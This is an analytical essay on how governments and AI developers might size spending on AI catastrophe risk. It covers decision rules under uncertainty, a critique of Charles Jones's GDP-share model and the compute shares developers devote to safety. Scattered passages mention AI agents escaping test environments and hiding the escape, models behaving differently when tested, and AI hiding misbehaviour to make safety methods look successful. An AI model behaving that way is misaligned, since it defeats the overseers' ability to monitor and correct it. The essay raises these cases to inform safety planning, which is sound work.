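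According to Mueller and Stewart, the Department of Homeland Security sometimes scored possible targets by adding the likelihood of an attack (up to 20 points) to vulnerability and consequences (up to 80 points), rather than multiplying them. A target with no chance of being attacked could therefore score 80 and outrank one that was certain to be attacked but scored 55 for vulnerability and consequences, for a total of 75. This method can divide a fixed budget among targets, though badly. It can't show whether any target is worth protecting.

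Insurance prices could provide an estimate of the missing probability. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year, which implies a yearly chance of losing it of less than 1 in 30,000. The true chance may have been higher, because the US government had agreed to help pay insurers' terrorism losses, which let them charge less.

Planners can also underestimate C. Airport security made some travellers drive instead of fly, and Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that this caused 500 or more extra road deaths a year. AI developers could make the same mistake by counting testers' salaries but not the benefits lost by delaying a useful model.

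### Worst cases and regrets

Some decision rules use no probabilities. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. The table shows the total cost (spending plus harm) of three safety budgets in millions of dollars, with regret in brackets.

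| Budget | No hazard | Moderate hazard | Severe hazard that spending can't reduce | Severe hazard that spending reduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0) | 91 (41) | 1,001 (0) | 901 (571) |
| 10 | 10 (9) | 50 (0) | 1,010 (9) | 710 (380) |
| 30 | 30 (29) | 60 (10) | 1,030 (29) | 330 (0) |

Suppose the planner thinks spending can't reduce the severe hazard, and so ignores the last column. The severe hazard is then the worst case for every budget, and it costs least with a budget of 1, so a planner using maximin picks 1. But a budget of 1 has a regret of 41 if the hazard is moderate. The largest regret is only 9 for a budget of 10 and 29 for a budget of 30, so a planner using minimax regret picks 10.

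If spending does reduce the severe hazard, the last column applies instead of the one before it, and both rules give a budget of 30. The worst cost with that budget is 330, compared with 710 for a budget of 10, and the largest regret is 29, compared with 380.

Neither result depends on the probabilities. The choice moves from 1 or 10 to 30 because of mitigation effectiveness, which is how much a given amount of spending reduces a risk. This effectiveness doesn't have to be high. In the last column, the three budgets remove 10%, 30% and 70% of a harm of 1,000. If all three percentages shrink by the same factor, maximin still leads to 30 as long as that budget removes more than 3.5% of the harm, and minimax regret does so above about 8.6%.

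A planner with this table could therefore leave the probability of a disaster unspecified, but would need to know whether spending $30 million removes 2% or 20% of the harm. That reduction is sometimes easier to study than the probability. A developer can tell a test agent to try to escape and count how often its monitoring catches the attempt, though a real escape may be harder to detect.

Maximin has the odd weakness of considering only the worst case. When spending can't reduce the severe hazard, that hazard alone leads a planner using maximin to refuse to spend 9 more, even though this would cut the total cost of a moderate hazard from 91 to 50.

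Worst-case reasoning can also support opposite decisions. Mueller and Stewart quote the security analyst Bruce Schneier's example of a nuclear power plant. The plant could melt down if a country builds it, but without it the country could run out of power and collapse into anarchy.

Minimax regret depends on which options are available, including ones that nobody would choose. Suppose we add a budget of 200 that prevents all of the moderate harm and cuts the severe harm from 1,000 to 700, while the smaller budgets still do nothing about the severe hazard. Its total costs in the three cases are 200, 200 and 900. The largest regrets for budgets of 1, 10, 30 and 200 become 101, 110, 130 and 199, so the chosen budget falls from 10 to 1. Anyone using this rule should check whether removing the extravagant options changes the choice.

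Both rules also treat a billion-to-one disaster the same as one with even odds once it is in the table. Whoever decides which disasters to include has a lot of influence over the budget, so that decision needs a written justification.

### Robust decision making

A table like this has only a few cases. Robust decision making uses a computer to examine thousands, looking for a plan that does acceptably well in most of them instead of very well in one. It suits capabilities-based planning, which also starts from a wide range of possible challenges. The analysis goes in a cycle:

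1. Analysts and decision-makers agree on the goals, the possible plans, the uncertain conditions and a model that connects them.
2. The analysts run each plan through many combinations of those conditions.
3. They look for what the failures have in common, such as a short warning time together with slow deliveries.
4. They change the plan to deal with those failures and run it again.
5. They show what each remaining plan costs and where it still fails, and the decision-makers judge whether those conditions are likely enough to matter.

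Officials consider probability at the last step, where it is easier to discuss. They may not know the chance of every kind of war, but they can argue about whether a particular combination of conditions is more or less likely than 1 in 10.

Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, applied the method to the mix of air-launched weapons the United States should stock. They combined a fast model that assigns weapons to targets with a program that generated many thousands of plausible 20-year series of military campaigns. They then tested different stockpiles against these futures. The strategy that held up best depended on both the mix of weapons and the rules for replacing them after each campaign.

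A requirement for a stockpile of a given size is incomplete without a rate of replacement. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles, uses 700 in a war, and has to fight another war of the same size four years later. If it replaces 50 missiles a year, it starts the second war with 500 and runs out. If it replaces 100 a year, it starts with 700, just enough. An AI developer's safety team has the same problem if one incident occupies it for six months and nobody has planned for a second.

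To choose an amount, analysts can repeat the simulations with different budgets. Suppose a plan meets its goals in 60% of simulated futures with $20 million, 85% with $40 million and 88% with $80 million. These percentages are shares of the simulations, not probabilities of success, so the small gain from spending more than $40 million is not enough reason to stop there. The 15% of futures in which the $40 million plan falls short may include the most likely ones, or the only catastrophic ones.

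The munitions study was a proof of concept, so it shows that the method can be used for defence planning but not that it leads to better results in real wars. The simulation results also depend on how far the analysts let conditions vary. Brookings' *Do low munitions inventories invite aggression* notes that early expert estimates of the length and casualties of recent American wars were often wrong by 100% or more. If analysts vary the length of a war by only 20%, the simulations will not cover errors that large, even if they run the model ten thousand times.

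Time is another constraint, especially for AI. Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues (2019), in *Air Force Capability Development Planning*, think a qualitative analysis can be done within 8 to 12 months, including collecting data and responding to the results. A frontier developer may release several models in that time, so it would need a much smaller analysis, or one it can update as new models arrive.

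The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim proposes a related method called robust satisficing. To "satisfice" is to meet a critical requirement without insisting on the best possible outcome. In *Uncertainty and Deterrence*, he recommends the option that would meet the requirement over the widest range of errors in the planner's expectations.

Suppose a developer can tolerate losses of up to $50 million a year. It expects losses of $20 million with a new automated monitor and $30 million with human reviewers. But the monitor is unfamiliar, so the developer thinks that forecast could easily be wrong by $20 million, and the one for the reviewers by only $5 million. The number of such errors each option can absorb is:

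monitor: (50 − 20) / 20 = 1.5

reviewers: (50 − 30) / 5 = 4

The developer should choose the reviewers, although their expected losses are higher. If it could tolerate losses of only $25 million, it would have to choose the monitor, because losses with the reviewers would exceed that limit even if the forecast were right. The method needs no probabilities, but somebody still has to decide which losses are tolerable and estimate how wrong each forecast might be. For an undescribed danger, that estimate is little better than a guess.

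### Committing in stages

A planner who expects to be wrong can leave part of the amount undecided and make it easy to change course. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, argues for this in *Driving in the Dark* (Danzig, 2011). He cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked 284 experts more than 27,000 questions about political and economic events and found few signs that expertise improved their forecasts. Danzig also lists events that American defence planners did not anticipate in 1990, including the breakup of the Soviet Union, the rapid rise of China and the invasion of Iraq.

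Danzig may be too pessimistic about some forecasts. Conetta and Knight's 1998 estimate of China's economic growth over the following 20 years was very close. But planners designing a tank would have to know where it will fight, against whom and with what fuel supply, which is much harder to forecast than economic growth.

He wants the Pentagon to shorten the time between deciding on equipment and delivering it, and to leave some choices open until late in the process. He prefers adaptable aircraft like the B-52 bomber, which he describes as essentially a flying box, to more specialized ones like the F-22 fighter. He also recommends buying cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and pursuing several competing designs even when one might seem enough. Pursuing several designs costs more if the original forecast was right, because the military pays for some that it later drops.

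Staged commitment adds a schedule of spending increases, which Danzig does not set out. A developer fixes the amounts in advance and ties them to warning signals, which Davis (2012) recommends in *Lessons from RAND's Work on Planning Under Uncertainty for National Security*. For example, it might spend $10 million a year on containing its agents, and promise to raise this to $30 million if any agent gets out of its test environment and to $100 million if one gets out and hides its escape. If the first warning signal takes five years to appear, the developer saves $100 million compared with spending $30 million a year from the start.

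The first stage should pay for whatever takes longest to build. Danzig describes an American military research programme that had shown it could make a million doses of vaccine against a previously unknown virus within 16 weeks, because it had prepared most of the production system beforehand. But making doses is only one source of delay. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, but neither Britain nor the United States approved a fully tested vaccine until December. By then, the official death toll was about 1.5 million.

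A good warning sign works even when nobody has predicted the cause of the harm. American detectors for biological attacks looked for a list of known germs, so an attacker could evade them by modifying one of those germs. Danzig suggested testing the blood of police officers and firefighters as they came off shift, to see whether unusual numbers had an infection of any kind. AI developers could similarly watch for any agent contacting computers outside its assigned network, whatever method it used.

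Fixing the increases in advance matters because people may argue about a warning for years. In Iraq, roadside bombs caused 50% to 80% of American deaths from the summer of 2005 to the spring of 2008. All the main types of bomb were apparent by 2005 at the latest, but the Pentagon did not act on a request for vehicles that could withstand them until late 2007. Officials objected that the vehicles might tip over, and military leaders hoped the wars requiring them would be short. A rule adopted in 2003 to buy such vehicles once deaths reached a certain number could have prevented much of that delay.

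Staged commitment fails when the harm arrives faster than the response. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months, and the developer needs 12 months to hire people and build new defences:

growth before the response is ready = 2^(12/4) = 8

The developer would have to act when the ability was one-eighth of the highest level it could tolerate. If the response took two years, the developer would have to act at one sixty-fourth, when the sign might be too faint to distinguish from ordinary errors. Releasing money quickly doesn't help much if nobody with the right skills is available to hire.

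Some abilities also appear too suddenly for a schedule that raises spending in several steps. OpenAI's models went from failing every time on AISI's Zero Energy network to succeeding on every completed run. Under a plan to increase security spending when models succeeded a quarter of the time, and again at half, both increases would have come due at once.

A developer may miss the sign if its models behave differently when they detect a test, or may be tempted to redefine the sign once acting on it becomes expensive. Outsiders can help with the second problem by checking whether the conditions for an increase have been met. A more serious problem is a danger whose first clear sign is an irreversible disaster. Waiting for that sign saves no money that matters, so the planner has to build the full response beforehand or openly accept the risk.

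## Calculating how much a country should spend on AI catastrophe risk

A government that can't count on a warning has to pay for protection in advance, so it needs to estimate how much to spend. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) finds that under most of the assumptions he tries, the United States could justify spending at least 1% of its GDP, the value of everything it produces in a year, on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. He counts only the lives of people alive today. One percent of GDP was more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026).

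Following the calculation step by step shows which unknowns matter most. One step also appears to contain an error that changes the answer.

### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones compares AI risk with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on work, travel and shopping to avoid the virus. Many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade is at least as large, so Jones suggests that giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce it could be worthwhile.

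He admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount. That amount also didn't remove the risk, since about 1.3 million Americans died anyway. In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) points out another difference. A country that prevents human extinction also protects every country that paid nothing, whereas people who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and a government that pays for a vaccine can give it to its own citizens first.

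Most of the Covid cost was income that people gave up, and millions of them could do so within days. The closest equivalent for AI would be income lost by developing it more slowly. A research budget of the same size is very different, because someone has to find useful work for it to fund.

### From the value of a life to a share of income

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This figure is based on what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At the same rate, each American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that is more than 5% of GDP a year.

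But this is the price of removing the whole risk, and nobody is offering to do that. To work out what to spend, Jones imagines a typical person with income y who spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. She should keep spending until the enjoyment she loses from the last dollar equals the value of the extra chance of survival it buys:

u′(y − x) = −δ′(x) × βV

Here u′ is the enjoyment from one more dollar of consumption, and −δ′(x) is how much one more dollar lowers the probability of extinction. V is the value of the life she would have afterwards, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. If s is the share of income she spends on safety, the condition becomes:

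s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 times what the average American consumes in a year. Jones then puts in numbers that he thinks are cautious:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

An effectiveness of 0.01 is modest, because doubling the spending would only reduce a 1% risk to about 0.993%. But nobody has observed how effective the spending is. In a July 2025 talk, Jones used 0.1 for effectiveness and 0.1% for the risk, which gives the same result of 1.8% of GDP. In a January 2025 draft, he wrote that spending at least that much was "likely optimal", but by March he wrote only that it "could be optimal".

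### The full model

Effectiveness should fall as spending rises, since the best measures come first. Jones therefore builds a fuller model, with these inputs:

| Input | Baseline | Range in his simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could ever remove | Half | None to all |
| Share of that removable part that one year's GDP would remove | Half | 0% to 99% |
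| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

In the baseline, half of the 1% risk is beyond anyone's reach. Each year's worth of GDP halves what is left of the other half:

remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^(years of GDP spent)

Spending the first year's worth of GDP cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%. A country that spends a share s of its GDP each year for ten years spends 10s years' worth in total, and (½)^(10s) equals e^(−6.93s).

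Jones's typical person is 40 and has another 40 years to live. She will have 30 left when the danger arrives, so he reduces the value of her life by a quarter. After discounting at 1% a year, it is worth about 122 years of consumption. Multiplying 0.5% by 6.93 and by 122 gives 4.23, and the condition for the best amount becomes:

e^(6.93s) = 4.23 × (1 − s)²

The last term is there because giving up consumption hurts more as people get poorer. As spending rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, and they are equal when s is about 15.8% of GDP. That level of spending leaves a risk of 0.67%.

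| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

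The equation also implies a risk below which the country should spend nothing, though Jones does not work it out exactly. With a 1% risk and zero spending, the left side is 1 and the right side is 4.23. The right side is proportional to the risk, so if the other inputs stay the same, it falls to 1 when the risk is 1% ÷ 4.23, or about 0.24%. Below that, even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. Just above it, the best amount climbs quickly. For the Covid-19 figure of 0.3%, the equation gives about 2.7% of GDP.

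Since nobody knows the inputs, Jones drew them at random 10 million times from the ranges in the first table. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. Counting one future generation raised the average to 18.4% and cut the share of simulations where the best amount was zero to 15%. If the risk could be as high as 10%, the average was 20.7%.

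The 8.1% average is not a recommended budget, because each simulation gives the best amount for someone who knows all the inputs, and a government has to choose one amount without knowing them. The range for effectiveness is also quite optimistic. Drawing evenly from 0% to 99% assumes a roughly even chance that spending a year's GDP would remove more than half of the removable risk.

### Ten years of costs and one year of consumption

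Jones's own figures don't support spending 15.8% of GDP a year. He estimates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% a year for ten years adds up to 158% of a year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk.

Spending a year's GDP to reduce AI catastrophe risk would cost each American about $85,000 and lower their risk of death by 0.25 percentage points. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. On these assumptions, the country should not spend the money.

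The error seems to be one of units. The country pays the share s in each of ten years, but the equation compares it with a life valued in single years of consumption, as if the country paid only once. Counting all ten payments divides 4.23 by ten:

e^(6.93s) = 0.423 × (1 − s)²

No positive s satisfies this, so the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero. The risk below which the country should spend nothing rises from 0.24% to about 2.4%. The published spending figures apply to risks ten times as large, so 8.3% of GDP would be right for a risk of 5% and 15.8% for a risk of 10%. By a rough calculation, more than 80% of the simulations with a risk of up to 2% would give zero spending, up from 33%.

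The short formula has the same fault. Its 1.8% is a share of one year's income, so a country spreading it over ten years would spend 0.18% a year, or about $56 billion. This is much more than the full model's zero, although the short formula looks more cautious. The results differ because fixing effectiveness at 0.01 in the short formula makes the first few billion dollars extremely productive, while in the full model the first dollar does little more than the billionth.

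These calculations concern the March 2025 version. The abstract of Jones's published chapter keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most cases.

### What the money would have to achieve

Correcting the units does not show that large spending is wasteful, because nobody has measured how much risk a year's GDP would remove. The break-even method avoids having to guess the whole curve. With 340 million Americans and $10 million a life, a 1% risk of extinction is an expected loss of $34 trillion. Dividing the cost of a ten-year programme by that loss gives the share of the risk it has to remove:

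| Yearly spending for ten years | Share of a 1% risk it must remove to break even | Share it removes under Jones's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| $100 billion | 3% | 1.1% |
| $310 billion | 9% | 3.3% |

In August 2025, Jones told an audience that spending $100 billion a year was "straightforward to justify". It would be if the programme could reduce a 1% risk to 0.97%, which seems a small reduction for a trillion dollars. Jones's baseline is slightly less optimistic, but it is also a guess, and he ended his July talk by asking what evidence there is on effectiveness. *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (Lashkari, 2025) raises planning for the worst plausible probability as an alternative to Jones's method, but worst-case rules also depend on how effective the spending is.

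The money could even do harm. Impatient_Longtermist (2025) summarised Jones's paper in a forum post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, and claimed that spending should be over a thousand times higher ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). One commenter replied that people who work on AI risk often accuse one another of making it worse, and that $100 billion a year might leave the world in more danger than spending nothing. This seems most plausible for research that also makes AI more capable, and is less of a worry for money spent on guarding model weights or isolating test environments.

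Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, thinks it is hard to separate spending on safety from slowing AI down, because most proposals for reducing the risk also affect development. The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *I think we will be ok*, writing that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right that slowing AI is the only known way, Jones's result is more useful for estimating how much lost growth the country should accept than how large a research budget it needs.

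Jones has not chosen between the possibilities he raised in his August talk, which were slowing down while investing in safety research, and concentrating on narrow AI, for example in medicine. He has also suggested taxing GPUs, the chips that run AI models, to pay for the research. Gilson quotes him as saying he can't give the exact amount, but it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

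### Whether extinction costs the sum of all lives

Jones assumes that extinction is as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, counted one by one. Chevalier tested this against what governments pay to stop asteroids. She estimates that American efforts since 2015 have halved a yearly risk of about 2.4 in a million that an asteroid devastates the country. Over ten years, this removes a risk of 1.2 in 100,000:

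340 million people × 0.000012 = about 4,080 expected deaths

The programme cost roughly $3 billion, or about $0.75 million a life. Jones values a life ten years from now at $7.5 million. With Chevalier's figure of $0.75 million instead, a safety programme would have to remove ten times as much risk to break even.

Chevalier's estimate depends on several guesses, including how much the programme has reduced the risk. She also counts only ten years of a reduction that she thinks is permanent, and counting more years would make the implied value of a life even lower. But a government's past spending is weak evidence of what it ought to spend. In a 2023 survey she cites, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority, so spending may be low because voters have trouble judging whether a budget fits such a small risk.

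Other ways of valuing extinction give far smaller numbers. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports $600 trillion from the legal scholar Richard Posner, who valued a life at $50,000, and $487 trillion from counting all the wealth in the world. At $10 million a life, 8 billion people come to $80,000 trillion, more than 130 times Posner's total. Wealth seems the wrong measure, because people value their lives for more than what they own. Posner's $50,000 is also hard to defend, because American agencies use 200 times as much for ordinary safety rules.

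Another reply on the forum pointed out that some charities save a life in poor countries for about $5,000. This is a good reason for a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible to fund those charities first, but it doesn't answer Jones's question of how much Americans should pay for their own safety.

A country that considers only its own benefit also leaves out about 96% of the people it would protect. Chevalier expects this to cause free-riding. If the United States pays for safety research, other countries can use the results without contributing, and if it slows its own developers, others may speed up. That would make the slowdown less effective as well as less fair, since it adds little safety if a rival builds the same system a few months later.

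### Later models

Growiec and Prettner, whose work Jones cites, reach an even larger figure by a different method in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They calculate that a government acting in everyone's interest would pay at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid extinction, even with the AI scientist Yann LeCun's low risk estimates. But they compare a risky future with a perfectly safe one, which assumes the payment removes all of the risk. Their 10% is the most that complete safety would be worth, so it doesn't show how much to spend on a programme that removes 3% of the risk.

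*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that the threat of extinction makes people more impatient, because they have less reason to save for a future they may not see. The greater the threat, the less they want to invest in preventing it. The effect is small at Jones's baseline, where a 1% risk over ten years is like adding 0.1 percentage points to the yearly discount rate. It would be substantial for someone who expects a 50% risk.

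Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, measures how much of their AI services customers lose when a developer moves computing power to safety research. In his main scenario, customers give up 11.5% of those services while AI is advancing to its final level, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. More of the computing power goes to safety research early, because knowledge gained early protects against all later risks. Gan says the numbers are a scenario based on judgements about risk, so the size of the fall is no better measured than in Jones's model.

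Some economists question whether the risk exists in the form Jones assumes. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like his "takes for granted" that a superintelligence with the wrong goals will harm people. Gans argues that an AI would have little reason to kill people who find it valuable and don't threaten it. Neither objection applies to the other danger Jones includes, that people will use AI to make something like an engineered virus.

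The timing of AI's benefits and risks could also make protection more expensive. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that the economic gains from AI come slowly because people remain necessary for some steps in most work, while the risks may come sooner because damaging one weak link can be enough to cause harm. The country would then have to pay for protection before AI had made it much richer.

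### Actual spending

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of donors, is the best recent source on charitable spending, though it leaves out governments and most of what companies spend on their own models. It reports that Coefficient Giving, by far the largest donor, was on course to more than double its AI safety grants in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, had directed $266 million to reducing AI risk by June, up from $89 million at the end of 2025. Macroscopic, another foundation, planned to give up to $100 million and the OpenAI Foundation planned to give $1 billion, but each figure covers all of the foundation's causes. Some of these sums overlap.

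Donors probably won't give more than $3 billion to AI safety in 2026, and the figure may be much lower. Even $3 billion would be about 0.01% of American GDP, or a hundredth of Jones's 1%. For the forum post's thousandfold gap to be right, total spending would have to be below about $310 million, and donors alone have almost certainly given more than that. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017, so funding has grown quickly.

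A country could afford far more than this. Lashkari puts American spending on preventing and limiting climate change, a danger with more predictable trends, at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. But 1% of GDP, about $310 billion, would exceed all private US investment in AI in 2025, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts at $285.9 billion. If each safety researcher cost $1 million a year, including computing power, that would pay for about 310,000 of them. No country has nearly that many people trained for the work, so most of the money would have to go to slower development, security or other measures that don't depend on scarce researchers.

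The next few billion dollars are much easier to justify. Raising donors' spending from $3 billion to $6 billion a year for ten years would break even if the extra money removed 0.09% of a 1% risk, or 0.9% of a 0.1% risk. A government could defend that increase without accepting Jones's model if it could name projects likely to reduce the risk by that much.

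## Setting the share of an AI developer's compute that goes to safety

Much of the work that could reduce AI risk has to happen inside the companies that build frontier models, because they have the newest models and the chips to study them. For these companies, compute is often a better measure of safety effort than money, since an hour of chip time spent on safety can't also train a new model or serve a customer. Several people have therefore proposed requirements based on a safety share, the fraction of a developer's compute, staff or money that goes to safety work. The amount required grows with the company, and nobody has to predict which danger will arrive. But someone still has to decide what the percentage applies to and what counts as safety work, and justify choosing 25% instead of 5%.

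### Where the proposed percentages came from

OpenAI made the best-known promise in July 2023, when it announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured so far to the problem over four years. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. That summer, OpenAI said it was keeping its commitment and had always meant it to cover safety efforts across the company. Both accounts could be true, because these efforts might include filters that block abusive requests. Outsiders can't check either account without a breakdown of how OpenAI uses its compute.

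The promise was also smaller than it sounded. The words "secured to date" fixed the amount in 2023, and OpenAI's computing capacity then grew from about 0.2 gigawatts that year to about 1.9 in 2025, according to its finance chief:

20% × 0.2 = 0.04 gigawatts

0.04 / 1.9 = 2.1%

Even if OpenAI kept its promise in full, the promised compute fell from 20% of its chips to about 2% within two years. The starting amount may have been larger if OpenAI counted chips it had ordered but not yet received. The announcement gave no calculation behind the 20%, which looks more like a bargain with the researchers OpenAI hoped to recruit.

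In their 2024 paper on managing extreme risks, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. In an earlier version, they described this share as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities, so it rests on a judgement about balance rather than a calculation.

The most detailed proposal, *How to pace the US frontier* by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that the American government require developers to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. The 70% is a compromise that would let companies keep earning money while they slowed down. The group spent about a week on the proposals and offers both figures as examples. It wants the government to adjust them as it measures how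 fast models improve.

A post on an online forum in November 2026 also proposed 25%, by analogy with the costs of nuclear plants. The analogy shows that an industry can survive while spending heavily on safety. It helps less in choosing the percentage, because nuclear regulators don't set one. They require particular protections, such as backup cooling, and the plant's owner pays whatever these cost. Much of a developer's safety compute would instead go to research, and nobody knows in advance what that will achieve.

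### Percentages of different things

These figures are hard to compare because they are shares of different totals. Gan's model of safety compute starts from a developer that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, so research takes 55% in total. If money were divided the same way as compute, a third of the research budget would correspond to about 18% of all compute. For the same developer, 5% of all compute is 9% of research compute.

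| Figure | Percentage of what | Roughly equal to this share of all compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge of 20% | Compute secured by July 2023 | 2% of 2025 capacity | Promise without a published calculation |
| One third, proposed in 2024 | AI research budgets | 18% | Judgement about balance |
| 25% minimum, proposed in 2026 | All compute | 25% | Example, to be adjusted later |
| Anthropic's 6%, July 2026 | AI research compute | 3% | One week's measurement |

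Whether the safety share is measured against total compute or research compute matters even more when the requirement also changes how much research a company does. Under the AI Futures Project's minimums, safety research would get 25% of total compute and capability research only 5%, so safety would get 83% of research compute. A developer could meet a requirement to spend a third of its research compute on safety without slowing down much, but meeting these minimums would require giving up most of its capability research.

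### What developers have reported

Anthropic has published one of the few measurements of this share. During one week in July 2026, safety work took 6% of the compute it used for AI research, and 12% of the compute it used for research done by AI itself. A single week is a small sample because training runs come in bursts. If a company uses 6 units of compute a week for safety, and its other research varies from 54 units in a quiet week to 154 in a busy one, its safety share will swing from 10% to under 4% without any change in the safety work.

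The higher figure for AI-run research would be encouraging if AI systems took over most research and the share stayed that high. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that safety research may be harder to speed up than capability research, because it is harder to tell whether safety is improving. For example, an AI system that hides its misbehaviour could make a useless safety method look successful. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to measure how much AI speeds up each kind of research, as well as how much compute and how many researchers each gets.

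OpenAI moved resources to safety after one of its unreleased models escaped its test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In September 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, reportedly put the shift at 5% to 10% of compute. If he meant all of the company's compute, the shift would double or triple a safety share of 5%. If he meant only research compute, it would add about 3 to 5 points to that share, assuming the same 55% of compute goes to research.

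OpenAI has also said that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to compute use (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The monitoring covers models at work, whereas the 20% pledged in 2023 was for research into controlling much more capable models. A 20% overhead is also less than a 20% share of compute. If the monitored work takes 100 units of compute and the monitoring takes 20, monitoring accounts for 20/120, or 17%, of the total. Its share of the company's compute is lower still if some of the company's work isn't monitored.

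Staff numbers provide another measure. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced a large staff reassignment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also called for new AI laws. The essay argues that the size of the risks depends on what developers do, including how carefully they train a model and how well they can see what it is doing. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* (Mathur) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

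A figure of 100 people means little without a total, since it would be 10% of a technical staff of 1,000 but only about 3% of a staff of 3,000. Moving people from capabilities to safety changes the balance more than hiring the same number for safety. If a company with 100 safety researchers and 900 capability researchers hires 100 more for safety, the ratio of capability to safety researchers falls from 9 to 4.5. If it moves 100 from capabilities to safety instead, the ratio falls to 4.

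The number of people a company assigns to safety doesn't always match the compute it sets aside for them. Fortune reported that researchers on OpenAI's disbanded team could not get enough chips, and a company could also reserve more chips than its safety researchers can use. Headcount will also become a weaker measure as AI systems do more of the research. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies track both headcount and compute, and that governments collect the compute figures in confidence, perhaps publishing only industry totals.

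### Raising the share by relabelling

A company under pressure to raise its safety share can move chips to safety work or relabel existing work as safety. Relabeling is easier, and it doesn't always involve lying, because a lot of research serves both safety and commercial purposes. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it less likely to do harm and also makes it a better product.

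Suppose a developer divides 100 units of research compute into 4 that serve only safety, 12 that serve both safety and capabilities, and 84 that serve only capabilities. Its safety share is 4% if it counts none of the mixed work as safety, 10% if it counts half, and 16% if it counts all. Each figure is defensible, and the company could move from 4% to 16% within a year without changing any experiments. Anthropic's 6% also depends on how the company treats mixed work, so it is comparable with another company's figure only if both used the same rule.

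Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an invented disclosure that is useful for seeing how far relabelling could go. The company uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 4% for research that does little to improve capabilities. Another 4% runs classifiers that look for misuse, 7% sits idle, and the rest serves customers. A determined public relations department could describe the same company in several ways:

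| What the company counts as safety | Reported share |
|---|---|
| Research that does little to improve capabilities, as a share of all compute | 4% |
| The same research, as a share of research compute | 6% |
| That research and the misuse classifiers, as a share of all compute | 8% |
| All of these, and idle chips "reserved for safety" | 15% |
| All of these, and a tenth of capability research under a new name | 21% |

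The last version would satisfy a requirement of 20%, although the company has done nothing differently.

A developer could also overstate safety's share through its choice of chips. Suppose it gives safety researchers 10% of its chip-hours, but on old chips that are half as fast as the rest. The researchers then get 5/(5 + 90), or 5.3%, of the useful computation. A requirement measured in chip-hours would therefore give the developer an incentive to assign its slowest chips to safety.

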